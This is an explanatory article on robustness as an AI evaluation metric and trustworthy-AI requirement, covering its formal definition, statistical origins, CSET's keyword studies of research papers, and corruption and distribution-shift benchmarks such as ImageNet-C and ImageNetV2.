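# Robustness as an evaluation metric in AI research and as a requirement of trustworthy AI

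## What a claim of robustness says

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's capacity to keep performing as it should when its inputs or surroundings change. Researchers use the word for something they measure, and they might report a percentage to support a claim that one image classifier is more robust than another. Regulators and standards bodies use it for something they require of developers. It appears in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and in the European Union's AI Act. Such documents, which list the properties an AI system should have to deserve trust, are called trustworthy-AI frameworks. Whether the percentage is relevant to the requirement depends on what exactly someone claims in calling a system robust.

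A model is a mathematical function, often a neural network, whose numerical settings (its parameters) a training algorithm has adjusted to fit examples. A system is the larger thing that people use, and it includes the model along with other software, hardware and sensors. Definitions of robustness in standards mostly concern systems, while researchers mostly assess models, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024).

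Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. The model learns from the training data, developers use the validation data to choose the training settings, and they hold back the test data to estimate how often the finished model errs. A metric is a rule that turns the model's answers into a number. The most common metric is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. A benchmark pairs a fixed set of test items with a metric so that different teams can compare their models.

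Test data normally come from the same pool as training data, so a test score measures performance on similar data. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it later processes, such as images from a new brand of camera. A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to an input or an operating condition. Some perturbations imitate corruptions, which are unintended degradations such as noise, blur or fog in an image. Others produce adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err.

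### The four parts of a claim

In everyday speech robustness is a property of a single thing, as when people call a coffee machine robust. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that in machine learning it is a relation, and that anyone who asserts it has four blanks to fill. The target is what must stay stable. The modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move before the claim fails. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if and only if

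for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target. The notation do(M) = m comes from research on causation and means that someone intervenes to set the modifier to m, instead of waiting for it to take that value.

This definition is demanding because it applies "for every" setting in the domain, so one bad setting defeats the claim even if it hardly ever occurs. A good average over many changed inputs does not establish the claim, since the average can hide a bad setting. Freiesleben and Grote require only that the target would stay stable if the changes took place, whether or not anyone makes them. A test tries some of the changes in the domain, and the strength of its evidence for the claim depends on how well those changes represent the others. Because a distance measures change in either direction, an unexpected improvement would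 also count against robustness. An evaluator concerned only about losses would have to count only losses.

Freiesleben and Grote use a classifier that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images as their running example. Suppose such a classifier gets 90 of every 100 test images right, and a hospital group then tries it under other conditions. The table lists five claims about it, with invented figures.

| Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance | Worst result | Does the claim hold? |
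|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X-ray machine | The group's three newer machines | 2 points | 89% | Yes |
| Accuracy | X-ray machine | The three newer machines and an old portable one | 2 points | 81% | No |
| Accuracy | X-ray machine | The same four machines | 10 points | 81% | Yes |
| Accuracy | Deliberate alteration of the image | Alterations too faint for a radiologist to notice | 10 points | 12% | No |
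| Each patient's result | X-ray machine | The group's three newer machines | 2 patients in 100 | 9 in 100 get a different result | No |

The classifier is the same in every row, and the first and last rows can both be true. Suppose the same 100 patients have their X-rays taken again on a different machine. The classifier may now misclassify five patients it got right before and correctly classify four it got wrong. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, but nine patients receive a different result.

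The tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that picks out emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The choice of target is easier to overlook, because "performance" sounds like one thing. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reduces the analysis to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" for use under the EU AI Act. It gives the example of a filter that selects videos safe for children. The filter needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks some acceptable videos. A detector of shoplifters may instead need high recall, meaning that it catches most shoplifters, and the shop may put up with false alerts. Overall accuracy would be the wrong target for the video filter, because it could stay level in a new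 setting while the filter let through more harmful videos and blocked fewer harmless ones.

Freiesleben and Grote think that a universal domain generally makes little sense, because every model's performance drops under some deployment conditions. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) uses a classifier of handwritten digits to show that even a modest-looking domain can make the requirement too strong. The classifier is locally robust on an image if it gives the same answer for every image within some small, fixed distance of it. It is globally robust for the digit 2 if it is locally robust on every realistic image that it classifies as a 2. Hornischer also assumes that gradual changes can turn any realistic image into any other while keeping it realistic throughout.

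An image that the classifier labels a 2 can be changed into one it labels a 7 through a series of images, each less than the fixed distance from the one before. If the classifier is locally robust at the first image, it must also label the second a 2. Global robustness requires local robustness at the second image too, so the classifier must label the third a 2, and so on until it must label the last image a 2, which contradicts its label of 7. Only classifiers that label every image a 2, or no image a 2, satisfy the claim.

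One can doubt the assumption about gradual changes, and Hornischer claims only that it has some intuitive plausibility. The paper's main theorem does not use it and relies instead on four general principles about robustness and trustworthiness. Hornischer concludes that requiring a fixed distance for all inputs is too strong and that allowing the distance to vary from input to input is too weak, and regards a probabilistic version as a promising start. In practice, a claim about a useful classifier has to allow for inputs near the border between two answers, either by leaving them out of the domain or by tolerating a certain share of failures.

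### Robustness and its neighbours

Accuracy describes how often a model is right on one set of data, and robustness describes how much its accuracy changes when conditions change. A model that answered "no COVID-19" to every X-ray would give perfectly stable answers but be useless. Less extreme cases cause more trouble. Suppose one model falls from 95% to 88% on images from a new machine, while another falls from 80% to 79%. With a tolerance of two points, only the second is robust, although the first is more accurate on both machines. Freiesleben and Grote address this by treating good performance under the original conditions as a precondition, without which analysing robustness has little point. A buyer would probably also want an acceptance threshold, a minimum level that performance itself must reach.

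Generalization, in its standard sense, is good performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data. A model can generalize in this sense without being robust. Freiesleben and Grote cite a 2020 field study in Thailand, where a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease had matched certified ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the images because the clinics had taken them in poor light. Researchers also speak of out-of-distribution generalization, which is much closer to robustness, but Freiesleben and Grote object that the phrase does not specify which other distribution is meant or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticizes current evaluation for measuring robustness mainly through standard generalization, with metrics such as accuracy.

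Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. This definition does not require that the conditions vary. If a classifier works with every X-ray machine in a hospital but runs on a server that crashes each week, the system is unreliable. The word is also used more loosely. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, begins with models that are accurate in training conditions but fail in real settings, which other writers would call a problem of robustness.

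A resilient system withstands unexpected events or changes, and degrades safely when it cannot keep functioning. An X-ray system that detects an unreadable image and passes it to a radiologist shows resilience in that case, even though its automatic diagnosis was not robust to the bad image. The boundaries between robustness, resilience and reliability are not settled. Wang and colleagues found that some ISO documents place robustness under reliability and others do the reverse, and that a survey of machine-learning testing equates robustness with resilience.

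### Where the word came from

Stigler (2010) dates the statistical use of "robust" to a 1953 paper by the statistician George Box. Box had been working for Imperial Chemical Industries near Manchester, in a laboratory that flexed samples of rubber and plastic until they broke. The usual methods of analysis assumed that errors were independent and followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. Box recalled decades later in *This Week's Citation Classic* that this was unlikely to hold for breaking strength, which depends on the weakest link in the material. He found that non-normal errors had little effect on tests comparing the means of groups but badly affected tests comparing their variances. He called the tests of means robust, in the sense of "insensitive to violation of assumptions". Some statisticians ran a variance test first to check whether the comparison of means was safe, which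 Box likened to putting out in a rowing boat to see whether the sea was calm enough for an ocean liner.

Peter Huber turned the idea into a mathematical theory in a 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted as Huber, 1992), which studied how to estimate the centre of a "contaminated" normal distribution, where a share 1 − ε of the data follows the bell curve and a small share ε follows some other distribution. For example, the mean and the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are both 3, but if someone mistypes the 5 as 500, the mean jumps to 102 and the median stays at 3. Huber found estimators between the mean and the median that are the most robust in a sense he specified. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model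 to be approximately valid. In the terms of Freiesleben and Grote, Huber had given the domain a precise form. Even statisticians still did not agree on what robustness meant, and Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, was already reviewing several possible concepts of it.

Machine learning researchers, like those in robust statistics, name an assumption and ask how much still holds when it fails. They usually assume that training data and later data are drawn independently from one distribution. A distribution shift violates this assumption. In Huber's work, the contamination is in the data used to compute the estimate, while most robustness tests in machine learning leave the training data alone and change the inputs given to the trained model.

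The 1990 software engineering glossary of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE Std 610.12) defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. According to Wang and colleagues, the survey of machine-learning testing built on this glossary and defined robustness as the difference in correctness between a system with perturbations and the same system without them. The machine-learning definition keeps the concern with correct behaviour under bad conditions, but the idea of "invalid input" carries over less well. A program can reject a date that contains letters, but a photograph that is foggy or has a few altered pixels is still a valid input with the same right answer, which the model has to find.

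### An ill-defined notion

Different groups of researchers use "robustness" to mean different things, partly because the word has several origins and partly because a claim of robustness has four things to specify. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025), a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, documents these differences. The team ran 156 keyword searches in four bibliographic databases and collected about 100,000 records. Removing duplicates and papers published outside January 2012 to July 2022 left 35,800. The team then read abstracts and discarded papers that needed specialist knowledge of a field such as healthcare, or that used "robustness" in a sense unrelated to machine learning. They analysed 560 papers and summarized about 370.

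They found that the notion of robustness is "ill-defined", and that subfields of machine learning approach it from different viewpoints. They distinguish two main branches: adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, and natural robustness, which concerns changes that arise without an attacker. It is hard to cover both with one definition. The survey defines robustness in general as the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters, but its account of the two branches is mainly about changes to the model's inputs. Related terms also vary in meaning. The preprint of the survey, *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), noted that "performance" could mean accuracy, precision, running time or robustness itself, depending on the paper.

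The search ended in July 2022, before the spread of chatbots based on large language models, and the filtering left out whole fields of application. But later work also found several meanings of robustness. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covered one of the fields that Tocchetti and colleagues had set aside, and extracted eight concepts of robustness from 274 publications. Input perturbations and alterations came up most often, in 27% of the recorded combinations of medical specialty, model, data and concept. The other concepts concerned missing data, wrong labels in the training data, imbalanced data, the choice of features, the choice and training of the model, external data and domain shift, and adversarial attacks. Tamponi and colleagues report a similar variety within computer vision, where papers have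 used "robustness" even for performance on held-out test data.

Freiesleben and Grote rejected the idea that "robustness" is only an umbrella term for unrelated phenomena, because their four-part definition fits the different uses. The healthcare review gives them some support, since most of its eight concepts can be read as modifiers, meaning things that may vary, such as the labels or the hospital. If so, researchers who disagree about robustness are often making different claims of the same form. Their results may still not be interchangeable. Balendran and colleagues found that the publications they reviewed addressed adversarial attacks only for deep-learning models, and missing data mostly for models that used clinical records, so two medical models both called "robust" may have no test in common.

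## How often AI papers mention robustness, and why

AI researchers often use the word "robustness", though they disagree about what it means. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted how often it and other terms from AI policy occur in research papers. They wanted to find out whether policymakers and researchers mean the same things by the words they share. Their paper, *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, is named after a character in *The Princess Bride* who doubts that another character understands a word he keeps using. The same researchers extended the work in *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which compared the research papers with policy documents from five countries.

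### The keyword counts

The team used a classifier to pick out 2,324,124 AI papers published from 2010 to 2021 from a merged collection of six scholarly databases. They then searched the papers' titles and abstracts for 13 keywords, nearly all taken from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and found at least one in 322,209 papers (14%). The number of these papers grew faster than the number of AI papers as a whole, especially after 2016.

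Reliability and robustness were the most frequent keywords throughout the period, followed by safety, security and bias. In 2021, reliability appeared in 14,812 papers, robustness in fewer, and accountability, the rarest keyword, in 276.

A paper that used two keywords counted once for each, but 88% of the papers used only one. Reliability and robustness were the most common pair, with 4,500 papers using both, or about 1.4% of the papers with any keyword. Probasco and colleagues warn against reading much into such pairs, because two very frequent words will often occur together even if a paper's authors see no connection between them.

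To find out what authors meant by the keywords, the team also read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all. They compared each use with the definitions in NIST's framework, which describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. Many authors used robustness in this sense, as a metric for evaluating a method they were proposing. One example was federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Other authors proposed ways to make algorithms more robust, and some only said that robustness needed further work.

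Several other keywords often described something other than an AI system. About a third of the papers on reliability used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. About half of the papers on safety used AI to improve safety in fields such as construction, medicine and manufacturing. The team reports no such group for robustness.

### How far the ranking holds

Robustness and reliability appear most often among the 13 words the team chose. The team also tried "valid" and "accurate", which come from the NIST framework too, but dropped them because nearly all AI research aims at valid results and accurate performance. For example, the search for "accurate" returned a paper that used the word only to say that people always need an accurate model for predicting housing prices. If "accurate" had stayed on the list, it might well have ranked first. Dropping it made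 sense because the team was looking for research on trustworthiness. But the team suggests that robustness appears often because it is a generally expected metric. If so, the word has the same problem as "accurate", though perhaps to a lesser degree.

It is also unclear whether the search counted the adjective "robust". The team's list pairs "reliability" with "reliable" and "explainability" with "explainable", but includes only the noun "robustness". The list in a follow-up study, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), also has only the noun. However, a table in that study lists "Robust" among the keywords found in two much-cited papers, which suggests that the search did match the adjective. CSET has posted the full query on GitHub, where this can be checked.

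The ranking could change depending on whether the search counted the adjective "robust", since authors can write "a robust method" in an abstract without using the noun. If the search missed the adjective while counting "reliable", robustness may be the most frequent of the 13 terms. If it counted the adjective, the total probably includes many papers that call a method robust only in passing.

Counts based on titles and abstracts are also better evidence of how often authors claim robustness than of how often they test it. An author can call a method robust in the abstract without reporting a robustness test in the paper, or can run such tests and leave them out of the abstract.

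Probasco and colleagues do not claim that the 650 papers they read, which were among the most cited, represent the rest. Papers on topical subjects can gather citations quickly, and ten of the 50 papers on privacy mentioned COVID-19. Even a random sample of 50 papers would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way for a share near one half. The team also doesn't say exactly how many of the 50 robustness papers fit NIST's definition. They wrote "many" in the 2023 study and changed this to "the majority" in the 2024 version, which could mean 26 papers or 45.

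Finally, the counts end in 2021, before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use, so they cannot show how common the word is in papers from 2025 and 2026. A later study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), covers 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 but does not count robustness separately.

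### Conferences and governments

Conferences and governments emphasize different terms from the ones most common in the papers. Probasco and colleagues examined the calls for papers of 11 leading AI conferences, which list the subjects organizers want papers on. Robustness appeared in none of the calls in 2019, three in 2020, two in both 2021 and 2022, and three in 2023. These small changes are not good evidence of a trend, partly because some conferences published no guidance in some years, particularly 2019, and two of the 11 meet only every other year.

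Three of the conferences mentioned robustness in their 2023 calls for papers. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added a track on "Safe and Robust AI". The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave robustness as one example of trustworthy machine learning, and the main conference on data mining listed it with fairness, interpretability and ethics. Reliability, the most frequent keyword in papers, did not appear in the calls in any year.

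To compare AI research with policy, Toney-Wails and colleagues read ten documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms appeared consistently (accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency), but robustness did not.

The table also shows how widely each keyword is spread across AI research. To measure this, Toney and Probasco used CSET's map of the scientific literature, which groups papers into about 166,000 clusters by citation links. For each keyword, they counted the clusters with at least one AI paper that used it.

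| Keyword | Clusters with an AI paper using it | Conferences naming it in 2023 calls | One of the six consistent policy terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 | 0 | No |
| Safety | 9,120 | 2 | No |
| Robustness | 8,758 | 3 | No |
| Bias | 7,334 | 2 | No |
| Security | 6,882 | 3 | Yes |
| Interpretability | 4,070 | 5 | No |
| Trust | 3,823 | 2 | No |
| Privacy | 2,620 | 8 | Yes |
| Transparency | 1,867 | 5 | Yes |
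| Explainability | 1,802 | 3 | Yes |
| Resilience | 1,188 | 0 | No |
| Fairness | 958 | 6 | Yes |
| Accountability | 608 | 6 | Yes |

The governments' six keywords include accountability and fairness, the two least widely spread, but none of the four most widely spread. The conferences are closer to the governments than to the papers they publish, since most conferences name privacy, fairness and accountability.

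Governments may still care about robustness despite this result. The team compared only the United States and four close allies, which left out the European Union, whose AI Act requires robustness. A list of consistent terms would also omit a term that mattered in only two or three of the five countries. The team annotated the documents under 19 themes, which did not include robustness or reliability. The Australian and US documents do cover something close to robustness under the heading of security, namely that a system should have backup options or degrade gracefully when someone attacks it.

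Part of the contrast is probably that a researcher can measure a model's robustness with a data set and a computer, while accountability depends on who answers for a system's mistakes. Most of the highly cited papers on accountability that CSET read discussed the concept or its importance without proposing a way to improve it in a particular case.

### Robustness as an expected metric

Probasco and colleagues suggest that the terms "robustness" and "reliability" may appear often in AI papers "in part" because they are "generally expected evaluation metrics". This is CSET's main explanation, and CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* also presents it as possible and partial.

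The evidence comes from reading highly cited papers. Authors were more likely to make comparisons with another method when they claimed robustness than when they used other keywords. They tended to claim that a proposed method was more robust than an existing one, rather than robust enough for some purpose. We would expect authors to use a metric this way. Someone who proposes a new method usually has to show that it beats older ones at something, and a robustness test can score both on the same changed data. This comparison needs no acceptance threshold, so one method can be more robust than another even when both perform badly.

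However, these comparisons do not show that anyone expected them. An author may have tried several metrics and reported robustness because the new method happened to outperform other methods on it.

Toney and Probasco tested the hypothesis with their clusters. They reasoned that a widely used metric should appear across many areas of research, while the name of a specialty should be concentrated in a few. In 18 clusters, at least a quarter of the papers used one of the 13 keywords. Robustness was the most frequent keyword in three of these clusters, and reliability and safety in one each. Toney and Probasco had expected more, because these were the three most frequent keywords overall. But when they counted the clusters in which each keyword occurred at all, these three had the highest counts. They took this as support for the hypothesis.

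The support is fairly weak, because a word that occurs in more papers will tend to occur in more clusters, whatever the reason for its use. A better test would have adjusted for the number of papers. A word can also spread through many areas of research without being a metric for AI systems. "Safety" appeared in slightly more clusters than "robustness", even though about half of the safety papers that CSET read were about using AI to make other things safer.

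Other evidence from CSET shows how small the specialty of robustness research is. Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, summarizes an earlier study with Helen Toner that looked for clusters of papers devoted to robustness, interpretability, or reward learning, which covers methods for teaching a system what its designers want. Robustness research had grown much faster since about 2017, but the clusters in all three areas together held just over 15,000 papers, less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million in AI clusters generally. Acharya and Toner found three clusters related to robustness, whereas Toney and Probasco found the word in 8,758 clusters. Most of the clusters where the word appears must therefore be about something else, as one would expect if researchers use robustness to evaluate methods developed for other purposes.

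Paper titles also suggest that robustness is a modest specialty. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) describes a search of the titles of all 1,918 papers accepted in 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The search terms were "robust", "adversar", "poison", "steal" and "attack", excluding the phrase "generative adversarial", which usually refers to a technique for generating images. The search returned 154 papers, or 8%, and further checks narrowed these to 91 papers on adversarial machine learning.

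In 86% of the AI papers, CSET's search found none of the 13 keywords in the title or abstract. This does not fit a strong version of the hypothesis, in which nearly every paper has to report robustness. However, authors may report an expected metric in the body of a paper without mentioning it in the abstract. Checking this would require counting how many papers in a random sample contain a robustness test anywhere in their full text.

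### Merits, reviewers and habits of writing

Authors also use abstracts to present the merits of their work, and robustness may be common because readers value it. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied such merits by reading the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every property that the papers' authors treated as desirable, across more than 3,500 sentences. They could therefore identify a merit even when authors described it without using a standard word for it.

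Performance was the most common merit, put forward in 96% of the papers, followed by generalization (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). Robustness was not among these six, which suggests that reviewers and readers may not have routinely expected it. However, half of the papers came from 2008 and 2009, well before robustness research began to grow quickly.

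The high figure for generalization may still help explain the popularity of the word "robust". An author who wants to claim that a method works beyond the data used to develop it can call the method general or robust, and many readers will understand the two words in much the same way. Jiang and colleagues, who based their study on Birhane's, sorted merits into ten groups, which include generalizability but not robustness. They note that authors often express generalizability indirectly, for example by writing that a method works in a variety of tasks. Computer vision, a field in which robustness tests are common, stood out for its emphasis on performance, generalizability and novelty.

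Authors may mention robustness because they believe that reviewers care about it. Birhane and colleagues point out that institutions use acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML to evaluate researchers, and that authors typically write their submissions to win reviewers' approval. Because space is limited, authors have to choose which merits to emphasize. This explanation seems plausible, but Birhane and colleagues studied papers, which are evidence only of what authors believe about their reviewers. Reviews would be better evidence, since one could count how often reviewers ask for a robustness test or criticize a paper for lacking one. Calls for papers are a poor substitute because they list subjects for research, and organizers have little reason to list a quality that they expect of every submission.

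Concern about dangerous applications could be another reason. *Adversarial for Good?* also examined the broader impact statements in NeurIPS papers. Some treated adversarial robustness as the end goal of the research, and these often said that AI systems need it before they are used in "high risk" or "safety-critical" settings. But authors naturally give social reasons when writing about social impact, and they give few elsewhere. Of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, only 15% explained how the project was connected to a societal need, and 68% mentioned no societal need or impact. It is therefore doubtful that concern for safety accounts for most uses of the word.

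Changes in how researchers write could explain some of the growth in the counts. Jiang and colleagues studied abstracts from robotics, computer vision, language processing and machine learning, and found that seven of their ten groups of merits became more prominent between 2013 and 2022. They infer that AI researchers have come to express their values more clearly. If so, the number of abstracts mentioning robustness would probably have risen even if researchers had tested for it no more often.

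Keyword searches also favour merits that have a standard name. Birhane and colleagues found that automatic methods, including keyword searches, skewed the results towards values that are easy to identify. Jiang and colleagues had more success with classifiers based on word lists, which scored between 0.71 and 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But Jiang and colleagues had built and tested their lists on hand-labelled sentences, and the lists included indirect expressions, such as "propose a technique" for novelty. CSET searched for little more than the keywords themselves. Authors who claim robustness usually use the word, so the search would find most of them, but it would miss many authors who wrote about accountability in other terms.

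### A word that fits many papers

Another possible reason why reliability and robustness are so frequent, according to Probasco and colleagues, is "the wide range of their usage". A word with more meanings can appear in more papers. Much of the range for reliability came from papers that applied AI to other systems. Robustness has a wide range mainly because a model can be robust to many kinds of changes, from deliberate attacks to wrong labels in the training data. A keyword search counts all of these together, so the total for robustness combines several kinds of research that might each have a modest total.

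The term's breadth of meaning is probably the best-supported explanation, since several independent reviews have documented that breadth, and the explanation requires no assumptions about what reviewers want. It is also compatible with CSET's hypothesis and may help to explain how robustness could have become a common metric. An author can choose among many measures of robustness, whereas accuracy on a benchmark is a single number. A method that is no more accurate than its rivals on ordinary test data may still do better on noisy images, with missing records or under a particular attack, and the author can correctly call any of these results an improvement in robustness.

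## Tests on corrupted and shifted data

An average-case test measures a model's robustness by averaging its performance over a chosen set of changed inputs. The tester either alters ordinary test images or collects new ones that differ from them, then compares the model's score on the changed images with its score on the ordinary ones. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers often assess robustness to corruptions this way, using a shared benchmark. Averages suit accidental changes, such as fog or a new camera, but are less useful for adversarial examples, because an attacker needs only one change that works.

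### ImageNet-C and corruption error

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a classifier trained on it usually assigns each image to one of 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned ImageNet's validation images into a robustness test called ImageNet-C. They programmed 15 types of corruption and applied each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of the image set. The table lists the types, with the error rates of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, in brackets, averaged over the five severities.

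| Group | Corruption types and AlexNet's error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (89%), shot (89%), impulse (92%) |
| Blur | Defocus (82%), frosted glass (83%), motion (79%), zoom (80%) |
| Weather | Snow (87%), frost (83%), fog (82%), brightness (57%) |
| Digital | Contrast (85%), elastic stretching (65%), pixelation (72%), JPEG compression (61%) |

AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of the unaltered ("clean") images, so a change of brightness hurt it far less than noise did. To put easy and hard types on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each type by AlexNet's error on the same type. Let E(c) be the model's error on corruption type c, averaged over the five severities, and R(c) the error of the reference model, here AlexNet. Then

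corruption error for c = E(c) / R(c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruption types, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

A model can get a good mCE just by being accurate on all images, corrupted or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a measure of how much the model loses:

relative corruption error for c = (E(c) − E(clean)) / (R(c) − R(clean))

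The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. The two measures can rank networks differently. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100, but a relative mCE of 105.0. On JPEG-compressed images, for example, ResNet-50 made errors about 47% of the time and AlexNet 61%, but ResNet-50's error rate had risen about 23 percentage points from its level on clean images, compared with 17 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that greater accuracy explained most of the apparent progress. Some other architectures improved on both measures, including ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

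Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference model can be used, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average of error rates. However, the choice can change which model ranks first. Suppose the reference model errs on 80% of noisy images and 40% of brightened ones. Model A, which errs on 60% and 20%, then has an mCE of 62.5 and ranks ahead of model B, which errs on 50% and 28% and has an mCE of 66.3. But model B has the lower plain average error, at 39% against 40%. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the mCE and the plain average, and notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. Small differences between mCE scores from different papers may therefore mean little.

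Both measures are based on accuracy. To measure the stability of individual answers, Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion test, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. They count how often the model's answer changes between neighbouring frames, whether or not the answer is right. When the image gradually changed in scale, a ResNet-18 network's answer changed from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time.

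### An example with two models

The choice of measure can decide which model counts as more robust, as the following invented example shows. For simplicity, it has only one type of corruption. The constant model answers "dog" to every image in a test with ten equally common classes.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
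| A | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| B | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Constant model | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 1.50 | 0 |
| Reference model | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 1 | 1 |

Model A's corruption error is its error on corrupted images divided by the reference model's, or 25/60. Its relative corruption error is its increase in error from clean to corrupted images divided by the reference model's increase, which is (25 − 10)/(60 − 40), or 15/20. Model A has higher accuracy on corrupted images and a lower corruption error, but model B has a smaller drop in accuracy and a lower relative corruption error, so a paper could truthfully present either as the more robust model.

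The constant model is as useless as the classifier that labeled every X-ray "no COVID-19", yet it scores better than A and B on the drop in performance and on relative corruption error.

Model A is probably the better choice for ordinary use. It is ten points more accurate on clean images and three points more accurate on corrupted ones, so it is more accurate on any mix of the two. Model B's smaller drop in accuracy would matter more if the operator expected much worse conditions than the test covered, since A's lead shrinks as conditions get worse, but the test provides no evidence that the lead would keep shrinking.

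Model B may also satisfy a robustness claim that A fails, for example that accuracy falls by no more than ten points, but this does not follow from the table. Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, the claim must hold at every severity in its domain, and an average drop of eight points can include a drop of 20 points at the highest severity.

### New photographs of the same things

Natural shifts are harder to specify than the corruptions in ImageNet-C, which were made by a program and are known exactly. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied a very mild natural shift by building a new ImageNet test set, later known as ImageNetV2, in the same way as the original. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the images that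 showed each class, using instructions that followed the original ones. The final set had 10,000 images.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for a wide range of models. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since a sample of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point.

Another suspect was overfitting to the old test set. Researchers had been comparing models on the same images for years, and might have selected models that happened to do well on those images in particular. In that case the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues found instead that the ranking of the models hardly changed, and that a straight line described the results well:

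new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with slightly more than one point on the new one. This is good evidence that overfitting did not get worse over time, though Recht and colleagues note that it does not rule out overfitting that reduced every model's accuracy on the new test set by the same amount.

Their leading explanation is that the new images were slightly harder because of small differences in how people had selected them. To test how much selection matters, they drew three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. They knew each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class. The set described above had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the 0.71 they measured for the original images. A second set averaged 0.85,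 and accuracy on it was only about 3 points lower, on average, than on the original images. A third set, made from the most frequently selected images, averaged 0.93, and accuracy on it was 2 points higher than on the original images.

Accuracy varied by about 14 points across these three sets, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks designed after AlexNet. The size of a drop on new data therefore depends heavily on who collected the data. A statement such as "the model loses 11 points on natural shift" means little without the name of the test set. The ranking of models is better supported, since it stayed nearly the same.

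### Effective robustness

If more accurate models also do better on shifted data, then a new method may raise shifted accuracy without doing anything for robustness in particular. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that removes this effect. They first fit a line through the results of standard models, which had no special treatment for robustness. The line gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this prediction:

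effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Suppose that in the invented example, standard models with 90% clean accuracy get 82% of the corrupted images right, and those with 80% clean accuracy get 69% right. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 82 = −7 points, and model B's is 72 − 69 = +3 points. Unlike the plain drop, this measure takes into account that standard models with different clean accuracies may lose different amounts of accuracy.

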